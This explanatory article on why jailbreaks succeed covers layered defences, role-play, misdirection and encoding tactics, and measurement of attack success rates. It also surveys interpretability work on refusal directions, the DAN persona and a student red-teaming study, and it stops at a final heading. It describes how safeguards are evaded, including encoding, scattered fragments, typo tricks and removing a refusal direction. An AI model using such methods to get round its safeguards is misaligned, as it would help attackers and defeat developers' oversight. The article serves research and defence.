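# Why jailbreaks work differently on different AI models: role-play, misdirection, encoding and layered defence

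## What a jailbreak is, what it must get past, and how success is counted

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give help that its developer has trained or set it to refuse. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Their developers forbid certain uses, such as help with weapons, fraud and malicious software, and a model will usually decline a plainly worded request for such help. But it sometimes answers the same request when the request is reworded, disguised or encoded. The term comes from mobile phones, where jailbreaking means removing the manufacturer's restrictions.

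Andriushchenko and colleagues found no single attack method that worked on all the models they targeted, a result cited in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026). Dhahbi and Thimmaraju infer that strengthening one defence does not automatically protect a model against other attacks. To study such differences, researchers have to separate what an attacker wants from the method used to get it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls the harmful outcome, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy, the hazard, and the means of obtaining it the attack. An attacker can use one method for many hazards, so a model's record on weapons questions is separate from its record against role-play.

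In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the user may be the victim. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports resistance to the two separately.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is dangerous, such as malicious code and instructions for crimes, and filtering does not remove all of it. Safety training then teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rated helpful and harmless. In another, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, the model criticises its own drafts against a written set of principles.

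According to Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, such measures suppress harmful knowledge the model has already learned but do not remove it, and a jailbreak gives access to it. On this view, refusal is a learned response to recognisable kinds of request. It can fail when other things the model has learned conflict with it ("competing objectives") or when a request looks unlike anything in the safety training ("mismatched generalisation").

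### From prompt to answer in a deployed system

Companies seldom rely on the model's own refusals alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stack of trained refusals, safety classifiers, offline detection and disruption of threats. A safety classifier is a separate system that reads the prompt, the answer or the model's internal state and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Anthropic combines safety training with classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls, which limit who may use a capability.

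A harmless example is enough to show how a request moves through these stages. Suppose a publisher runs an assistant for readers of its detective novels and has configured it never to reveal the murderer. A reader then asks the assistant who committed the murder.

The input classifier reads the user's exact wording before the model replies and can block the request before any forbidden text exists. But it can't see the answer, so it has to estimate from the prompt alone what the model will do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this in tests of an older Anthropic system. They scattered fragments of a request through a longer, harmless-looking text and left the model to assemble them. Such attacks often became detectable only once the model had started to reply.

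The model itself processes the whole prompt together with the developer's standing instructions. It has to work out what the user wants before it can answer, so it may recognise a disguised request that a word filter would miss. But it cannot check who the user is, and an investigator and a fraudster might ask the same question about how a fraud works.

If the model begins a harmful answer, an output classifier can still stop it. Some systems check the finished answer before delivering it. Others check the text in batches as the model writes and stop it when they detect harm, by which time the user may have read the opening lines. An output classifier can judge the answer without being misled by a story in the prompt, but it can also miss harm that is clear only when the prompt and answer are read together. In tests reported by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers had the model replace the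 names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words, so the answer looked harmless on its own. The researchers addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt that led to it. They also trained probes, small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probes add very little computation.

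When a request is flagged, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply instead of refusing outright. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" once moved a conversation with the model Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. This is a mild case of false refusal, which means blocking or refusing a legitimate request. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false refusals by setting its classifiers with a "safety margin", so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

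The last defence is reviewing the logs. This can't undo an answer, but comparing many conversations may reveal a harmful request that someone split into innocent-looking questions. OpenAI has widened the context it monitors for high-risk users, and its model refuses a broader range of requests from their accounts. In an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic listed offline monitoring, a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

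People disagree about which of these stages an attack must beat to count as a jailbreak. After a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, since the method only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals. By the definition used here, that is a jailbreak of the model. Whether the whole system failed depends on what the classifiers would have done with a more dangerous request. Success rates differ greatly depending on whether the test includes classifiers. Anthropic reports that its first generation of input and output classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% against an unguarded model to 4.4%.

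### Role-play, misdirection and encoding

The detective-novel assistant also illustrates the tactics. A role-play attack places a harmful request in a persona, story or imagined setting. The reader might ask the assistant to speak as the retired inspector, telling old colleagues how the case ended. A misdirection attack disguises the request with a false purpose, a harmless-looking task or harmless surroundings. The reader might claim to be proofreading the last chapter and ask for a table of every character's part in it. An encoding attack puts the request, or its answer, into a cipher, an unusual script or another form that hides its plain wording. The reader could shift every letter of the question one place along the alphabet and ask for a reply in the same form.

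These three tactics are harder for some stages to handle than for others. A word filter on the input would miss the shifted letters but might well catch the inspector's story if it mentions the murderer. The model has to decode the letters before it can use them, and if it can't, it will fail to answer for reasons unrelated to safety.

Real attacks often mix these tactics. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered fragments through the input as misdirection, and who also had the model's answer encoded when they needed to get past the output classifier. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested prompts that combined a respectable purpose with an unusual answer format and a request for euphemisms.

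Researchers' categories match the three only roughly. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 30 published attacks, uses the label "contextual wrapper" for role-play and stories but also for requests to analyse a document, which would count here as misdirection. Its "formal wrapper" turns a request into code, an equation or a structured document, which may present a harmless-looking task, hide the wording, or do both. "Obfuscation and reconstruction" comes closest to encoding, and a separate class covers attacks designed to combine several disguises. Maple and colleagues file each attack only under its dominant mechanism, which makes results easier to tabulate but hides the mixing. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju group fiction with false research purposes because both target how a system interprets the user's intent. Comparing "role-play" results between studies therefore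 first requires checking what each study counted as role-play.

### Static or adaptive, universal or narrow

Attackers also differ in what they do after a failure. A static attack applies a fixed transformation, such as shifting every letter by one place, regardless of the model's answers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker or a program uses those answers to revise the attack. Fang and colleagues arrange their attacks along such a scale, from methods that build one prompt and stop to methods that query the target repeatedly and refine the prompt each time. Methods in the middle try many random variants and keep whichever works, without using failures to guide the next attempt.

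Maple and colleagues use static prompts, sending each one once and never revising it during the test, but some came from methods that had already refined them against another model. A model's resistance to static prompts is weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker, who can see that a prompt has failed and change it.

Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, while a narrow one works on a few. Anthropic includes breadth as one of four axes in its draft scale of jailbreak severity because a broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets and is more likely to cover every step of a harmful task that takes several. Anthropic also suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. It says that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks and that someone will probably find universal ones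 in time.

To test for universal jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight target questions and recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of them. An answer counted if it earned at least half as many points on a marking scheme as the answer from a model without safeguards.

### Counting success

Most studies report a single figure, the attack success rate:

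attack success rate = (responses judged harmful ÷ attack attempts) × 100%

Because a large test yields thousands of responses, researchers usually use a judge model, a language model that decides whether a response is harmful. They have to tell it what counts as harmful, and Maple and colleagues found that studies define this differently. Some count an attack as successful if the model does not explicitly refuse, while others require an answer that fulfils the harmful aim of the request.

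The table below covers ten invented attempts against one model. The strict judge counts only full answers, and the lenient judge counts everything except a complete refusal. The last column follows Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's scoring for partial leaks, which gives the four kinds of response weights of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

| Response | Attempts | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Partial-leak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
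| Complete refusal | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal that reveals some details | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Most of what the user asked for | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Full answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate | 10 | 10% | 60% | 37% |

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking even if no judge makes a mistake. A second model that refuses completely seven times and answers fully three times would score 30% on all three counts. It would look three times as vulnerable as the first model under the strict judge, but half as vulnerable under the lenient one.

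A model may condemn an act and then explain how to carry it out, so Maple and colleagues score each response on two separate scales, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. For most hazards, the highest score on either scale is enough to count the response as a violation.

The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates are generally the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each request. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The figure of 392 comes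 from a comparison in which one method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses to each request, while its rival scored 31% on the same model using one response to each.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests from an earlier study, without any disguise, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. They drew 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

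The requests also need checking. In the same set of 160, Chouldechova and colleagues found supposedly harmful questions that the companies' policies do not forbid under any reasonable reading, such as one about using adult dating apps. In the earlier study, between 31% and 52% of the requests, depending on the model, had "succeeded" with no attack applied, so an attack success rate means little without this baseline.

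Judges also make plain errors, and Maple and colleagues measured substantial ones in both directions in their own. The damage is greatest when the errors differ between models. On average,

measured rate = (share of harmful responses caught × true rate) + (share of harmless responses flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two models both give harmful responses to half of all attacks. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should report a judge's accuracy for each model and each kind of attack. As a real instance, they cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that their judges often mistook one safe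 behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this error on other models.

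## Theory and measurements inside models: why safety training leaves several different gaps

The terms "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalisation" come from *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). The researchers wanted to explain why simple tricks still worked on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the most capable and most heavily safety-trained models. They could not see inside either model, so they reasoned from how developers train such models. They then tested 30 attack methods with 32 harmful requests adapted from the companies' red-teaming, and labelled the answers by hand.

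### Two ways for safety training to fail

Developers train a chatbot for several things at once. It should continue text in a likely way, do what the user asks, and refuse harmful requests. Under competing objectives, a prompt sets these aims against each other, and refusing loses. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the formula that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In outline, training maximises

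score = rating of the answer − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (accuracy at predicting ordinary text)

where β and γ are weights. Safety enters only through the rating, which also rewards helpfulness. The other two terms reward the model for writing much as it did before safety training. A prompt can exploit this by making a refusal an unlikely continuation of the text. When the researchers told GPT-4 to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, it gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests, but only to 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. A set of rules against the usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of requests, and the same rules turned into their opposites worked on none. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, and not just their presence.

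Mismatched generalisation arises because models learn from far more varied text in pretraining than in safety training, so they have abilities that safety training didn't cover. The researchers' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned it from the web, but its safety training probably included few harmful requests written that way. The model gave harmful answers to 34% of requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, to 9% when only the request was, and to 6% when only the reply was.

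A toy model with invented numbers shows how the two failures differ:

log-odds of refusing = harm signal − pull towards answering

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance of refusal, and higher values mean refusal is more likely. Suppose a plain harmful request produces a harm signal of 4 and a pull of 1. The log-odds are 4 − 1 = 3, and the model refuses 95% of the time. A story with strict instructions might raise the pull to 6, and a cipher might instead lower the harm signal to −1. In both cases the log-odds fall to −2 and the refusal rate to 12%. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which of these changes occurred, although the two need different fixes.

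### What the account predicts

A role-play attack leaves the harmful request readable and adds instructions to stay in character, so it should work through competing objectives. An encoding attack should work through mismatched generalisation. Misdirection is harder to classify. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists claims that a request serves education or research under competing objectives, because they appeal to helpfulness. But Wei and colleagues list replacing sensitive words with synonyms, and burying a request among unrelated ones, under mismatched generalisation. A false purpose could also work through both mechanisms, by making an answer seem more useful and the request seem less harmful.

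Greater capability could make a model harder or easier to jailbreak. A more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request inside a story, which strengthens the harm signal. It may also follow elaborate instructions more faithfully and read more ciphers, which lets attackers use inputs that safety training has not covered. The 2023 results include examples of both effects. The figures below show the share of the 32 requests that drew a harmful answer.

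| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Whichever of 28 attacks worked | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 resisted the role-play prompt somewhat better than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer against Base64 only because it could not read the encoding, so 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and it withstood every role-play attack in the set. However, it also refused a harmless control question written in the same role-play prompt, and other kinds of attack still worked on it.

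Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not remove either failure. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it. Later evidence supports their conclusion about size. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that hides the request in program code. It succeeded 35% of the time against a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 69% of the time against the version with 70 billion. They attribute the greater compliance of large models to a better understanding of adversarial prompts. The result is also consistent with the weak link between capability and robustness in red-teaming contests.

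The account could be wrong in several ways. Role-play would belong with ciphers if personas worked by hiding the harm from the model, and there would be little reason to speak of separate gaps if training against one tactic protected a model against all the others. The two categories may also explain too much, because almost any successful attack fits one of them after the fact, and the strongest attacks of 2023 combined both. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a prominent hypothesis and the causes of these failures insufficiently understood. To test the account properly, researchers needed to measure the harm signal directly.

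### Probes, and what Kirch and colleagues found with them

As a model reads a prompt, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Anyone who can download a model's weights can record its activations and train a probe on them to predict some property of the text, as Anthropic does for its safeguards.

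A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

predicted probability = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A non-linear probe can also detect combinations of features, such as a feature that matters only when another is present.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. The paper applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and reports 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. It tested five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used a judge model to label the answers. The median success rate across methods was between 2% and 26%, depending on the model, and the best method differed between models. A request in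 the form of an encyclopaedia article did best on Gemma 7B, at 35%, while a role-play prompt succeeded more than 90% of the time on a Mistral model that had no explicit safety training.

The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new examples of attacks they had already seen, they predicted success with over 80% accuracy for three models and at least 70% for the other two, where guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues then trained new probes ten times, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful attack methods, and tested them on the missing one. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Non-linear probes also failed this test. Only the probes for the Mistral model generalised consistently better to the missing method.

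Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. But part of the result could arise because some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe can score well just by identifying the method. That doesn't help with a method the probe wasn't trained on. Probes do pick up such incidental cues. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested one by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of another, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests at 0.933, but it also separated two collections of entirely harmless text at 0.792, which can only reflect differences of style or subject.

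The same probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack, all of which scored well below the blocking threshold. By contrast, *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports that an activation-based detector generalised well to harmful goals absent from its calibration. So a detector may generalise to new harmful requests but not to new ways of disguising them.

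Prediction alone doesn't show that the features cause anything, so Kirch and colleagues also changed the activations and watched the answers. With a linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weights:

new h = h ± α × w

where α sets the strength. With a non-linear probe, they adjusted h in small steps until the probe's output had moved a set distance towards success or failure. They kept only changes that left the model's score on a general knowledge test about the same. On 100 plain harmful requests, the changes from non-linear probes nearly doubled the attack success rate in one direction. In the other, they reduced harmful answers more than a round of extra safety training on the same data. Linear probes had less effect, although their predictions had been almost as accurate. The features therefore do influence whether a model complies. Kirch and colleagues add that features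 common to all attacks may still exist in a form that their probes could not find.

### Does refusal run along one direction?

Work on refusal itself had pointed towards something much more uniform. Andy Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, averaged them again over harmless ones, and took the difference:

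r = average of h on harmful requests − average of h on harmless requests

This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding it while a model processes a harmless request makes the model refuse. To remove it, researchers subtract whatever part of the activations lies along it:

new h = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. If activations had only two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), removal would leave (0, 4). Across a range of open chat models, this small edit was enough to switch off refusal of harmful requests. Researchers still use the method: *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts one such direction per layer and checks it by adding and removing it.

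Jailbreak prompts seem to act on the same mechanism from outside the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations line up much less closely with the refusal direction when it processes adversarial prompts. If jailbreaks worked only this way, defenders might be able to stop every tactic by guarding a single quantity.

Later work found more than one direction related to refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues searched for regions of directions that control refusal and found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including hate speech, help with crime, and questions too vague to answer. These directions were clearly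 different, with a typical cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

When Joad and colleagues added any one of the eleven directions, however, the model refused more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, from moral disapproval to a curt statement of confusion. The choice mattered more when they removed a direction. Removing one computed from a single category undid 0% to 74% of refusals of harmful requests, depending on the category and the model, whereas removing one computed from a mixture of all eleven categories undid 70% to 87%. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, they found a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal and many specialised ones. One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal without describing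 everything that leads to it. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what their direction represented. It might be refusal, "harm" or "danger". The difference matters because the theory of competing objectives implies that a model can detect harm and still comply.

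In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. A chat system inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Activations at the last token of the message grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last formatting token grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept were grouped with other harmful requests at the first position, but with accepted requests at the second.

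*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested whether the two signals do different jobs by adding a question to the end of harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" here answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may act rather shallowly, by making the usual words of refusal more likely. This qualifies what "refusal" means in the paper, but the harmfulness direction still changed the model's judgement of the request.

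Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal without reversing the harm signal. They built a detector that uses the harm signal and tested it on persuasion attacks against the model Qwen2. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) provides the closest test for role-play. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into four role-play settings. In four open models, refusal of the harmful requests fell from 41–99% to 0–10%. They then measured how strongly the activations still separated harmful from harmless requests, with 1 being the strength without role-play. Where role-play had overcome a refusal, the separation in the later layers of three models was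 still 0.75 to 0.80 at the request. It fell to 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the answer begins, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 where the model still refused.

Both this result and the effect of instructions are close to what competing objectives predicts. Adding instructions about the task and output to a scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 54 percentage points on average, and adding a persona to both raised it by another 12. The main comparison has a flaw, because most of the plain prompts came with a standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked. However, Gemma showed the same internal pattern, and its set-up was the same in both conditions because it accepts no system message.

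Part of a model's tendency to answer harmful requests may come from ordinary text prediction. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied attacks that supply the opening words of the model's own reply. On a small Qwen model, these attacks cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. When Kwon prevented the early part of the reply from drawing on those opening words, refusal rose to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked a similar amount of information from elsewhere in the prompt. Blocking the opening words in the same way in a model without safety training reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. The opening words therefore influenced the text independently of safety training, as expected if pretraining supplies one of the competing objectives.

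### Different routes past the same refusal

Chua and colleagues compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, recording both signals at the end of the prompt and again while the model wrote its harmful answer.

| Attack | Harm signal in prompt | Refusal signal in prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Repeated rewording of the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
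| Request hidden in program code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona attack fits the competing-objectives explanation, and the code attack fits mismatched generalisation. Rewording, which is mostly misdirection, looks more like a failure to recognise harm than helpfulness outweighing safety, so the theory's usual classification of disguised purposes under competing objectives does not always hold. Oddly, the model complied with the reworded prompts even though they activated the refusal direction, which fits better with several refusal mechanisms than with one.

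In the retired inspector's story, the request for the murderer's name would be plainly visible, and the detective-novel assistant would answer because the scene called for it. If the request were written in shifted letters, the assistant might not recognise it as a request for the name.

This suggests how to reconcile Kirch's result with a shared refusal mechanism. Different attacks may block the same mechanism in different ways. A probe that has learned to detect a strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal would miss a code attack, where both signals are weak. It could then do worse than chance, as many of Kirch's probes did. This explanation remains a conjecture because it combines studies that used different attacks and partly different models.

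How a jailbreak succeeds may also depend on the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that various jailbreaks greatly reduced the harm signal in Vicuna 13B but reduced it much less in MPT 7B. In Qwen 14B, one persona attack succeeded on 96.88% of requests although the harm signal dropped comparatively little. The same prompt can therefore work on two models for different reasons, and a fix for one may do little for the other.

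Chua and colleagues tried such a repair by training models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together, both in the prompt and during the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of the rewording attack fell from 47% to 6%, but that of the code attack fell only from 35% to 29%. This would make sense if the code left little harm signal for the training to connect to refusal. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced the rewording attack's success rate to 5%, but the code attack's rose to 46%. These figures come from single training runs, so the rise may be noise. Even so, refusal training did not carry over to code, as we would expect from mismatched generalisation.

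### Correlation, intervention and the size of the models

A feature that appears whenever an attack succeeds does not necessarily cause that success. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), researchers set to zero the three internal features that each of four successful attacks activated most strongly. The model still produced harmful content in all four cases.

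Interventions can mislead as well. When Kwon replaced the activations at the start of a reply with their average over harmful prompts, the model refused every time. It also refused every time with the average over harmless prompts, because the edit had broken the forced continuation. A narrower edit, which added only the harm direction, had a much smaller effect but gave better evidence of a specific cause. It restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size.

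An edit that restores refusal does not necessarily make a usable defence. Chowdhury and colleagues reduced harmful answers to held-out requests in all four of their models by shifting activations at the start of the reply. But one of these shifts also raised refusal of harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and by 87 in Gemma.

All of these measurements require access to a model's weights, so only the company itself can make them on a closed system such as GPT-6 Astra. Most of the models here have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the results may differ for models of other sizes. When Chua and colleagues repeated their training on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it cut the success rate of the code attack from 69% to 24%, a far larger drop than on the small version. The larger model may register more of the harm in a request written as code, even though it complies more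 often than the small one before the extra training.

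## Experiments on role-play: personas, stories and imagined settings

In the role-play attacks that Chowdhury and colleagues measured, models complied with harmful requests even though they still detected the harm. Chatbot training helps explain this. After pretraining, a model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Later training teaches it to speak as one character, a helpful and harmless assistant, and a role-play attack asks it to speak as a different one.

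### How a story gets past a refusal

A persona adds its own standard for a good answer. The detective-novel assistant should help readers without naming the murderer, but a convincing retired inspector would tell his old colleagues the name. If the prompt also insists that the model stay in character, refusing would mean playing the role badly, so the model faces competing objectives.

Novelists, game designers and teachers also have good reasons to ask a model to play unpleasant people, so a developer can't simply train it to refuse such requests. An attacker, however, wants only the part of the answer that still works outside the story. A reader can delete the inspector and his colleagues and keep the name. Unlike a villain's rage, working instructions for a crime are also still usable once the story is removed.

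A word filter on the prompt has little to block, because the attacker may describe only the scene and leave the model to supply the dangerous details. Comparing prompts by meaning doesn't help much either. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mapped jailbreak prompts from the internet by meaning and found that most were close to ordinary requests to play a game or a character.

The answer provides better evidence for a classifier, since instructions have to appear there to be of any use, but early output classifiers were uneven. When Shen and colleagues applied OpenAI's moderation tool to the answers, it lowered the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43 percentage points but the average across all prompts by only 9.

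### "Do Anything Now" and its successors

The best-known early persona was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a character supposedly free of OpenAI's rules. The earliest copy that Shen and colleagues found appeared on a Reddit forum in January 2023. Over a year, they gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Many later versions of DAN combined the persona with other tactics, such as claiming that the model was running in a developer mode.

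The researchers then combined 55 of these prompts with 390 forbidden questions and sent each combination five times. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time on average, and 99.8% with the most effective prompt. But it answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt, because the set included subjects such as political campaigning and legal advice. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the prompts raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

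By November 2023, the average success rate of old jailbreak prompts on a new version of GPT-3.5 had fallen to 10.3%, below the 41.6% for questions asked without a jailbreak prompt. The model refused even to add 1 and 1 when asked inside a prompt that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. The change seems to have made the model refuse because of the prompts' familiar wording, regardless of the question inside them. Random typing errors in a tenth of the words raised the success rate of the best remaining prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%. Claude v1.3 may have had a similar weakness, since it had refused a harmless control question in a role-play prompt.

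Later models differ widely in how they treat such prompts, so a jailbreak's age is a poor guide to whether it still works on a particular model. Static role-play now almost always fails on Anthropic's models. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) tested a persona prompt called AIM on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. AIM, which was already circulating in 2023, tells the model to play a harmful character. With the prompt translated into nine languages, Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of harmful requests.

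### The Italian red-teaming challenge

The experiments above start from existing prompts. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) instead gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva 7B in conversation. Minerva is a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks ranged from obtaining harmful information to revealing a secret word. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

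The researchers labelled each dialogue by hand, using seven families of tactic. Many dialogues belong to more than one.

| Family | What the attacker does | Dialogues | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants false premises or bad examples, or escalates gradually | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Assigns a role, story or innocent setting | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
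| Persuasion | Appeals to authority, emotion or urgency | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Hides the request in a complicated task | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets other instructions against the safety rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access to the model | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the form of the text | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
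| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of the dialogues and 57% of the successful ones. Their large share of the successes mostly reflects how often students tried them. Dialogues that used them succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 12.0% (80 of 668) for the rest. This three-point gap could be chance, especially as each student contributed about 28 dialogues on average. Role-play was probably popular because anyone can invent a character without technical skill, so its popularity is weak evidence of how well it works. The highest success rate, 23.5%, came from 51 dialogues that used trigger phrases found by software in earlier research.

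We also can't credit role-play with every success in its row, because the family includes false purposes such as academic research, which we count as misdirection. In combined attacks, role-play itself appeared 331 times and false purposes 240 times. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Nearly half of all attempts to break one arbitrary rule succeeded, so a family that students happened to use more on that task would look more effective than it is.

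DAN was still in use and succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues (32%), but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 53%. DAN also combines a fictional frame with instructions that conflict with the safety rules, so this result doesn't show the effect of the persona alone. Minerva is far weaker than the leading commercial models, so the ranking may not hold for them.

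Giarrusso and colleagues also tested the taxonomy as a defence. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 detected 66% of the attacks, and 78% when its instructions included the taxonomy. Because all 91 dialogues were attacks, the test didn't measure how often the added instructions would lead GPT-5 to flag an innocent story.

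### Keeping a model near its assistant character

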